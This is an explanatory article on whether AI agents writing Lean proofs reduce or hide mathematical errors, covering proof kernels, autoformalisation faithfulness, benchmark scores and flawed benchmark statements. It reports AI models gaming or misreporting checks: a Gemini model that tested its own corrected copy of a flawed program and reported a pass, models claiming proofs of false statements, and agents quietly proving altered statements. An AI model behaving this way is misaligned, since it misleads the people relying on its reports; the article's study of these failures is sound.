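# Do AI agents that write machine-checked mathematics reduce errors or hide them?

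## What does a proof checker certify when an AI agent wrote the code?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in the program's formal language, and the program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from what came before. Coq, Isabelle and Mizar work this way. Most AI systems that write such proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 and which a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has developed since 2023.

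Proof checkers matter far more now that language models can produce pages of fluent mathematics in a minute. Fluent writing was once some evidence that the writer knew the subject. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao remarks that AI has broken this signal, because its arguments "will always look convincing" whether they are right or wrong. Having the model write its proof in Lean is appealing because looking convincing does not help a proof pass Lean's checker.

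### Lean, its kernel and its library

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs alike. A small example comes from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He defines a number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. He then asserts that 3 is odd and offers k = 2 as the evidence. Lean rejects this immediately, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. (With k = 1 it would have gone through.)

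Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program that does little else, confirms that each step obeys the rules of Lean's logic. Everything else, including the editor, the automation and any language model, only proposes proofs to the kernel. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Important proofs are now checked by several kernels.

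Most people who use Lean import Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that holds more than 270,000 theorems, by the count in de Moura's *Lean* (2026). Someone who wants to prove a fact about compact sets, for example, uses Mathlib's definition of "compact".

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A file that contains it still compiles, with a warning, so people can write a statement and prove it later. An axiom is a proposition that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and users can declare their own, which is risky because a single false axiom is enough to prove any statement. `sorry` itself uses an axiom that can prove anything, according to the Lean reference manual. As a safeguard, Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, and one command prints the list.

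An AI agent here is a language model that works in a loop with these tools. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, built a fairly typical one. The model drafts some Lean code, or asks a second model for a draft, and looks up names in Mathlib to see whether they exist and what they mean. It sends the code to Lean, which returns error messages, such as an unknown name or a real number where Lean expected an integer. The model uses this compiler feedback to repair the code and tries again until Lean reports no errors or the budget runs out. Textbook Formalizer, a system covered in *Beyond the Library* (2026), ran this kind of loop at a much larger scale, using more than 20,000 agent instances on a 500-page combinatorics textbook with about 340 target theorems, at a cost of $100,000.

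### Proving a given statement, and writing the statement too

Sometimes a person supplies the formal statement, a theorem written in Lean with `sorry` where the proof should be, and the agent must replace the `sorry` with a proof. If the statement is frozen, meaning nobody can alter it, acceptance by Lean's kernel is about as strong a guarantee as mathematics offers.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and no human will ever read it all. Lean's kernel can certify the proof, but not that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. That can be checked against Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which is a few lines long and predates the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), people from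 the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched this definition exactly. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies "both the statement and the proof".

In the other kind of task, called autoformalisation, the agent starts from ordinary mathematical prose and writes the formal statement itself. The kernel can establish that the proof proves the theorem in the file, but not that the theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind, because it has no access to the original prose. Mathematicians have been arguing over a version of this problem since September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean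 guarantees the logic, while the community is still debating whether the theorem answers the original question.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show how small the slip can be. Their sentence is "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", the extreme value theorem from a first course in analysis. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. A correct Lean version looks like this:

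```lean
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K)
    (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

The last line means that there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. This version is faithful, that is, it has the same meaning as the informal sentence.

Without the `nonempty` line, the theorem is false, because the empty set is compact, every function is continuous on it, and it contains no point x. A literal translator might well leave the line out, since the English sentence never mentions that condition. Lean would still compile the theorem, because compiling a bare statement only shows that it is well-formed. The mistake should come to light when somebody tries to prove the theorem, since no proof exists. It is worse if the `sorry` stays in place and other people build on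 the theorem. Applying it to the empty set gives an element of the empty set, which is a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

Finally, we can restore the `nonempty` line and swap the two quantifiers, so that the conclusion becomes `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. For every y in K there is now some x in K at which the function is at least as high, because we can take x = y. The kernel accepts a one-line proof, and the list of axioms is clean. The proof uses neither continuity nor compactness, and none of the content of the extreme value theorem remains.

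Mohammad and Sheikh consider this last failure the most likely in practice because the statement stays provable. Checking in Lean whether the trivial version is logically equivalent to the faithful one would not expose it either, since any two provable statements imply each other. In a pilot study, they found that 19% of a leading system's formalisations of graduate-level analysis departed from their source in some way.

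### Where an error can survive acceptance

Problems can start in the informal source, before any Lean is written. Of the 227 textbook statements on which Zhang and colleagues tested their systems, 18 were false as printed or had lost context during extraction. An agent that translates a false claim literally produces a formal statement that nobody can prove. It may instead turn the claim into a true one without telling anyone. Readers would sometimes want that correction, but they will wrongly believe that Lean has confirmed the original claim.

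Errors can also be in the statement, as the swapped quantifiers show, or in the definitions it uses. One exercise in the same test set is to prove that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation reads well, but Mathlib, for convenience, gives every square matrix an "inverse", which is zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies all the hypotheses but does not contain the identity. This makes the formal statement false, and a reader would have to know Mathlib's convention to notice. The three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

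An error can also get through at the acceptance check, if "Lean accepted it" means less than it appears to. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a verified theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that these marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is a `sorry`. Printing the axioms reveals this, and for the Riemann hypothesis Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard ones. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, as code that might mislead the user, though whether agents exploit such gaps is an empirical question. For high-stakes cases it recommends the tool Comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and Comparator rebuilds the agent's work in isolation and checks that the theorem proved is the one in that file. This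 still depends on several assumptions listed in the manual, including that the person wrote the trusted file correctly.

### Why one number is not enough

The compile rate is the share of all tasks for which Lean accepts the output as well-formed. The faithful rate is the share of all tasks for which the output compiles and a reviewer considers it faithful. The reviewer may be a person or a judge, meaning a language model that grades the translation. A hidden error is an output that Lean accepts even though it does not state, or does not prove, what somebody asked for.

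Whether agents reduce errors or hide them then turns on two quantities: how many correct results come out, and what share of the accepted results are wrong. Either is easy to make look good at the expense of the other. An agent that submits one safe theorem a year has no hidden errors, and an agent that submits everything that compiles will pile up more correct results than a cautious rival, along with a great deal of rubbish. For translated statements the second quantity is simple arithmetic:

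share of accepted results that are wrong = (compile rate − faithful rate) ÷ compile rate

The two can move in opposite directions, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues they did. They ran GPT-5.2 on the 227 statements with no tools, and 54 of its translations compiled. Two judges accepted 45 of those and turned down 9. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled; the judges accepted 127 and turned down 76. So the number of good translations nearly tripled, while the share of compiling output that the judges rejected went from 17% to 37%. (Judges also reject some faithful translations, so the true share of errors is somewhat lower, and newer models do far better than GPT-5.2 on the same statements.)

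Whether the feedback helped depends on whether someone reads the outputs before using them. A user who reads every one gains 82 good translations but has more to read. Adding the outputs to a library unread also brings in 67 translations that the judges rated bad, and these passed the same check as the good ones.

### Two expectations

Lean's developers see machine checking as the remedy for unreliable AI mathematics. "We need Lean to verify the math and code AI produces," de Moura told a conference in May 2026. He argues this most fully in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), which is mostly about software. Tests cover a fixed set of cases, and a capable enough AI can write code that passes those cases and fails on all others. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes, because it covers every possible input. He argues that the AI need not be reliable, since people only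 have to trust a kernel small enough to audit. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* extends this to mathematics, saying that mathematicians can now use AI-generated proofs of lemmas "without worrying about AI hallucinations".

Critics answer that the risk has moved to the specification. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by a group of proof engineers on the forum LessWrong, warns that a formal proof "might not prove the thing you think it proves" and could create a "false sense of security". The engineers write that it is very common to define a concept slightly wrong and so make the proof accidentally trivial. They also describe asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program in which they had deliberately planted a flaw. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass.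 Although this was a test, not a proof, an agent makes the same mistake if it proves a theorem about a corrected copy of what it was given.

The two camps partly agree. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura himself writes that somebody has to read the theorem statements and confirm that they capture the intended mathematics, a "human contract that no amount of automation can eliminate". Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question.

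People still disagree about how much work that leaves for the human, and whether the human will do it. De Moura argues that statements are short and that formal mathematics is much easier to read than to write. He is plainly right about the Riemann hypothesis, where people could read a few lines that mathematicians had written beforehand instead of 17 million. The critics' case looks stronger when the agents also write the statements. For a textbook with 340 target theorems, someone has to compare 340 statements with the book and check every definition that the agents made up. The $100,000 spent on the agents does not cover that reading.

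## How often do agents produce proofs that a checker accepts?

Success is easiest to measure when people have already written and frozen the formal statements, since it is then just the fraction that the agent proves. Agents have quickly become very good at proving such statements, although their scores depend heavily on how much money and how many tries each theorem gets.

### Competition problems and textbook exercises

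PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada in which the median score is typically zero. A team at the University of Texas at Austin translated the problems into Lean by hand. When Tsoukalas (2024) introduced an early version on the Lean community's chat forum, he reported that the methods his team had tried proved 1 of 640 problems. By December 2025 the record was 462 of 660, and that month Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph Prover* (2025) that its own system, Aleph, had scored 637 of 672. The company reached 668 two weeks later and all 672 in August 2026, in a run that its *Aleph Prover* (2026) describes in some detail.

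Aleph needed repeated attempts to reach its perfect score. Logical Intelligence first let it spend up to $100 on each problem, then reran the failures with a limit of $300, then $1,000, and gave the last few another $500. Counting the failed runs, a proof cost $74 on average, and the most expensive one cost $1,469. Aleph called Lean's checker about 2,500 times per problem, and 37,061 times for one of them. In 28 problems, it noticed that the Lean statement didn't match the English one and proved a corrected version, which the benchmark's maintainers then adopted. None of this makes the proofs less valid, since earlier failures don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. But while the score shows that Aleph can prove every problem in the benchmark given enough money, it doesn't show how often a single cheap attempt would succeed. For comparison, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat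 team, 2026) reported 41.5% on PutnamBench in March for a model that anyone can download, with up to 220 attempts per problem.

Solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available online, so a private test is a useful check. *ProofBench* (2026), from the benchmarking company Vals AI, describes the company's private test of 100 problems at roughly graduate level. Lean experts wrote and reviewed the formal statements. A model has 40 turns to search Mathlib and run Lean, without internet access, and may submit one proof. As of October 29, 2026, three Claude models and Aleph had proved all 100. The cheapest of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cost 56 cents and took about six minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a leading model from February, had proved 26.

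Scores depend partly on who checks the proofs and which proofs they accept. In Aleph's first run on ProofBench, Logical Intelligence's service reported 100 proofs out of 100. Vals AI recompiled every file, found that one proof was incomplete because the budget had run out, and recorded 99. (Aleph proved that theorem in a second run with a higher budget, for $113.) Vals AI also accepts proofs in which Lean settles a step by running compiled code, which requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Accepting them raised seven models' scores by one problem each. A low score doesn't always mean that a model submits wrong proofs. DeepSeek V4 got only 16 because it usually uses all 40 of its turns without submitting anything, but nearly everything it does submit is correct.

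### Theorems from research papers

Scores on research mathematics vary more. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 Lean statements that took ten months to write by hand. Each is the main theorem of a paper published since 2020 in the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The statements were released without proofs on August 17, and by October 2 outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had proved all 40, a system built on GPT-5.6 Sol had proved 34, and one built on DeepSeek V4 had proved 33.

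That is remarkable for theorems of this calibre, but they are not a typical sample. The *Annals* published 207 papers in the period, and Browning and colleagues began with the ones whose theorems are easiest to state in Lean. They formalised none of the 74 they rated hardest to state, because Mathlib still lacks the definitions. The exercise has produced checked proofs for about one in five of the journal's recent papers. All 50 theorems already had published human proofs, which the submitting teams could read. The teams also differed in computing budget, number of attempts and amount of human help.

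Having the paper is not always enough for an agent to prove a theorem in Lean, because the proof must also include every result it relies on that isn't already in Mathlib. Some of the 50 theorems depend on the classification of finite simple groups, a result that nobody has formalised and whose proof runs to more than ten thousand pages.

The *Annals* statements are part of lean-eval, a public leaderboard run by Lean's developers. Anyone can submit a proof, and Comparator checks it against the official statement. Most of the problems are hard theorems that people have already proved informally. Axiom Prover has solved 264 of them, including Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's theorem on the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. Teams submit only the proofs they complete, so the count doesn't show how many theorems they tried and abandoned.

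ArXivLean, a test by Tim Gehrunger, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev, is harder because the agent has to find the proof itself. Its 41 theorems come from the abstracts of papers posted in March and April 2026. A language model drafted the formal statements and a human expert checked them (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). The models could run Lean, search its libraries and save lemmas, but they couldn't search the web, so they couldn't look up the papers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved 7 of the 41, or 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proved 6.

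Lean itself was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad when it wrote its proofs in prose, and it correctly answered 74% of a set of research questions that ask for a number or a formula. But proving a single ArXivLean theorem may take thousands of lines of code on subjects that nobody has formalised before.

The 17% is probably out of date. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) said in October that no model proves more than 20% of ArXivLean, but it was citing the April write-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which proved 6 of the 41, also proved 26 of 100 on ProofBench, where the best models have since reached 100. *AIPROVER* also mentions that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in only eleven days. I'd treat 17% as a floor for current models.

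### The same models without a checker

Whether Lean reduces errors depends partly on how often AI proofs go wrong without it. Dekoninck and colleagues measured something close to this in the spring with a test called BrokenArXiv. They altered 87 statements from recent abstracts to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 claimed to have proved 28% of the false statements, and otherwise spotted the problem or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.4 claimed to have proved 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95%.

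GPT-5.5 wrote Lean proofs for 17% of true research theorems and prose "proofs" for 28% of false ones. The two sets of theorems differ, and a model may be less sceptical when asked to prove something than when asked an open question. Still, with frozen Lean statements, the checker would have rejected every attempt to prove the false theorems, because no proof of them exists.

First Proof, an exercise from February 2026, gives a second baseline. Leading mathematicians set ten research problems from their own fields that they had already solved, and AI systems attempted them in prose. OpenAI published an unreleased model's attempts at all ten on February 14. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, OpenAI said that after hearing from experts, it thought at least five of the ten proofs were very likely correct, and several others were still under review. It had also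 thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

By OpenAI's own account, one in six of the proofs it had at some point believed was wrong, and it took outsiders to establish this. Ten problems are too few to estimate a rate. The conditions were also loose. Staff suggested strategies worth retrying, asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of a few attempts by hand for some problems.

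Models have improved a great deal since February, but their prose proofs still go wrong in ways that AI reviewers miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that two constructions from representation theory, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, coincide. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. These cases are not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate.

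### OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its Astra model, on problems where it said the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, a well-known question about operator algebras. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Each result came with a Lean proof. The software company noze reviewed the code in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* and found no `sorry` and no added axioms in the ten main files.

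Mathematicians have since gone over the results by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, gathered these reviews and found no confirmed, surviving error in any of the ten main results. The most serious complaint came from a specialist who wanted a major revision of one chapter because its analytic passages were too compressed. A reviewer of another chapter reported an error but withdrew it when it turned out that software had dropped an overbar from a formula while extracting text from the PDF. Sienicki and Sienicki assessed the published reviews and did not reconstruct all ten proofs, so their finding depends on the quality of those reviews.

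The October release was far larger. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and some were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with catching the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside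 experts.

This looks like a natural experiment, since one company released checked and unchecked proofs from the same model on the same day. But the comparison depends on whether the three withdrawn papers had Lean proofs, and the public record doesn't include that. The first paper very likely had no complete and correctly stated Lean proof of its main result. If it had, the result would be true, and the sign error in the prose would have called for a correction instead of a withdrawal. The two dependent papers might still have had Lean code that took the faulty construction as a hypothesis, because a theorem of the form "if this object exists, then the following holds" compiles whether or not the object exists.

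Even if all three papers were unchecked, the comparison would show very little. The same sign error invalidated all three, so they count as one independent failure. About 58% of the main results had no Lean proof, so a single error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not be in an unchecked one, even if Lean made no difference. Breaking down the 14 revised manuscripts by whether they had Lean code would be more informative.

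The checked and unchecked papers probably also differ in other ways. Formalising is not always slow. For the Navier–Stokes result in September, OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But the *Annals* project found that in some subjects Mathlib lacks the definitions needed even to state a theorem, and papers in those subjects are probably over-represented among the unchecked ones.

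The number of withdrawals is a poor estimate of the number of errors, because mathematicians have read few of the papers closely. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a co-author of the *Annals* dataset, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In the same article, Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

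Lean code doesn't settle every dispute about what OpenAI has proved. On October 26 the company announced that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem, and the physicists handling the release later published the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem doesn't accept without further properties. The objection is to the announcement, so the kernel's acceptance of the code doesn't answer it.

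### Attempts that nobody counted

OpenAI's successes alone don't give a success rate, which also depends on the number of failures. Willison remarked in August that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that "we did try other major problems without success", but Brown didn't give a number.

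In October OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. The 372 published families equal about 9% of that number, but this isn't a success rate. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out. Some of the published families are also only partial solutions. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, Infobae reports, and OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well.

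Failed attempts can also raise the share of published results that are false, at least when the proofs are in prose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proves 300 theorems correctly out of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. Even if reviewers catch 98% of the wrong proofs, 74 get through, and about a fifth of the 374 published results are false. If the model had attempted only 600 problems and proved the same 300, 6 wrong proofs would get through, about 2% of the published results. A reader who sees only the published papers can't tell these two cases apart.

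If the statement is frozen and the kernel is sound, no wrong proof gets through, however many attempts the agent makes. This is the strongest argument for Lean when agents can make thousands of attempts. Aleph called the checker 37,061 times on a single Putnam problem, which cost money but did no harm. The same number of rounds of prose with a human referee would almost certainly have ended with a convincing mistake.

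Proof checking gives less protection against errors when the agent also writes the formal statement, because a mistranslated theorem is often easier to prove than the real one. For example, the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped was proved in one line. If an agent works through thousands of hard problems and keeps whatever Lean accepts, it will fail to prove most of the theorems it translated correctly but keep the ones it accidentally made trivial. Mistranslations are therefore likely to make up a larger share of the accepted proofs when the problems are harder.

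## How often are the test problems themselves wrongly stated?

The scores in the previous section count a problem as solved when an agent proves its frozen Lean statement. If that statement is wrong, the agent gets credit for a different theorem or fails at one that nobody could prove. Such mistakes are common. The best estimate comes from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public library of research problems in Lean. People with Lean expertise review every statement before it is added, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that a later audit of 100 randomly chosen statements found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Mohammad and Sheikh found a slightly higher error rate, 19%, among AI translations of graduate analysis, although the subjects and criteria differ.

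### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched much more widely but less deeply. They ran automatic checks over five popular benchmarks: miniF2F (488 competition problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises), FormalMATH (5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials). Other groups have ported, corrected and re-released several of these, so the checks covered 13 versions with about 10,300 entries. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the program also proved that there was a defect.

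Most of the checks look for places where Lean's conventions differ from a mathematician's. For example, Lean defines x/0 as 0, while mathematicians leave it undefined. When a statement contains a/b, the checker uses a few of Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero. If the tactics fail, it prints a warning. Other checks can prove that a statement is faulty. One tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a case where the hypotheses are true and the conclusion is false. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

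Far fewer than half of the 10,300 problems are faulty, despite the 4,833 warnings. A warning means only that the tactics failed to prove that b is nonzero, and they succeed in only about 60% of the cases where the statement guarantees it. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, 13 were false alarms. One statement can also set off several warnings, and the same problem can appear in several versions. Seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F, and two of those contain identical statements.

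The 398 proved defects aren't an error count either, because 199 of them are axioms declared in ProverBench. A prover could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything, but its presence doesn't show that anyone mistranslated the problem. FormalMATH gives a cleaner figure of 141 proved defects in 5,560 problems, or about one in 40. These counts include only defects that a simple program can prove. Such a program can't check whether a true and sensible theorem is the one the textbook asked for, so the real share of faulty statements is probably a good deal higher.

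### How a statement goes wrong

Sometimes the translator leaves out a hypothesis. One CombiBench problem takes 997 points in the plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that at least 1,991 points are red. The original Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point, so the theorem was false until the maintainers added the condition.

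Translators also leave out part of a problem. One from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality.

Subtraction causes errors because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. A FormalMATH problem compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, the second set is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, which contains the first, {2, 5, 10, …}. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the second set becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. The first set now contains the second, which makes the formal statement false.

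Division by zero caused the most warnings (1,518). Someone who writes x/x = 1 on paper implicitly assumes that x is not zero. In Lean, 0/0 = 0, so the identity is false unless the translator states that condition.

Finally, the hypotheses can contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. A CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word therefore satisfies the hypotheses. A model proved the theorem by deriving this contradiction, without doing any of the combinatorics. The maintainers have since corrected the statement.

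Audits of test problems can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V. The ProofNet version omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional, and they mistakenly write that the theorem needs it. The proof only needs the map's kernel to have a complement, and every subspace of a vector space has one, given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts. The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

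### Scores move in both directions

An unprovable statement lowers every prover's score. To test this, Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven defects that made them unprovable, corrected them by hand, and ran two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Such defects lower a strong prover's score more than a weak one's, because a weak prover would fail most of these problems even when corrected.

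Statements that are too weak raise scores. A ProofNet exercise concerns groups with 312 elements. The task is to show that, for at least one of the primes p that divide 312, such a group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup. The Lean version forgot to say that p is prime, so p = 1 and the trivial subgroup will do. ProofNet#, a version that people corrected by hand, repairs statements like this, and the provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested scored lower on it. (Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the statements: a bug in older versions of Lean credited DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with at least three theorems that the kernel had never checked.)

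In the Formal Conjectures sample, 4 of the 14 unfaithful statements were unprovable, which caps any honest score at 96%. Three were weaker than intended, and the other 7 differed slightly from the originals but were at least as hard. The best model in the paper's comparison, Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools, proved 68 of the 100, so these errors hardly affect the ranking. They matter more as scores approach 100%. By then somebody has found and repaired the unprovable statements, as Aleph did with the 28 mismatches it noticed in PutnamBench, but a statement that is too easy causes no failures, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

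Correcting a benchmark also means deciding what the prover has to do. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked miniF2F by hand and found plain errors, as well as many formal statements that include the answer, so the prover only has to confirm what a contestant would have to find. They released two corrected versions, an easier one that keeps the answer in the statement and another that makes the prover find it or choose it from the original multiple-choice options. Scores on the two versions measure different skills, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that researchers often don't specify which version of miniF2F they used.

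The checkers still find defects in some corrected versions. Both of Ospanov and colleagues' releases have 8 proved defects, and ProofNet# has 1, down from 5 in ProofNet. The miniF2F version from the company Harmonic has none, but its statements are not always faithful to the original problems. One problem defines a new operation by a ∗ b = a^b + b^a and asks for 2 ∗ 6. Harmonic's Lean statement leaves out the operation and states only that 2^6 + 6^2 = 100.

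### Erdős Problem 124

Harmonic also makes an agent called Aristotle, which drew attention at the end of November 2025. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran it on problem 124 from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which collects the problems of Paul Erdős. Within hours, Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof of the problem, which had been open for almost thirty years.

The problem concerns distinct whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of d₁, …, dᵣ, with each power of each number used at most once.

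The answer is yes, and the proof is short if the powers include d⁰ = 1. List all the powers in increasing order and let x be any entry. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), because 1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these up over all the bases gives at least x − 1. So each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, and Brown's criterion then implies that sums of entries from the list cover every positive integer. Without the 1s, the sums are too small for this argument to work. Erdős and three co-authors asked about that harder version in 1996, with the extra condition that the bases have no common factor.

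Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community's forum whether a solution by the AI system Aristotle was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that it was stated correctly. Bloom explained that Erdős had asked an easier and a harder version, and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appears in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who said more firmly that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis".

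Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, but Bloom's account suggests that the Lean statement was a reasonable translation of what Erdős wrote, apart from an unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof didn't use. Any slip was probably Erdős's own, and comparing the Lean code with his 1997 text would not have caught it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the entry in Formal Conjectures, now states the two versions separately and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easy one.

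### Later cases

Other Erdős problems besides 124 were also misstated. In a guest post on the Xena Project blog that December, Alexeev described formalising solutions to about ten Erdős problems with ChatGPT and Aristotle. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention some of the faults that turned up, including a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and, in Problem 480, a condition on m that should have been on n.

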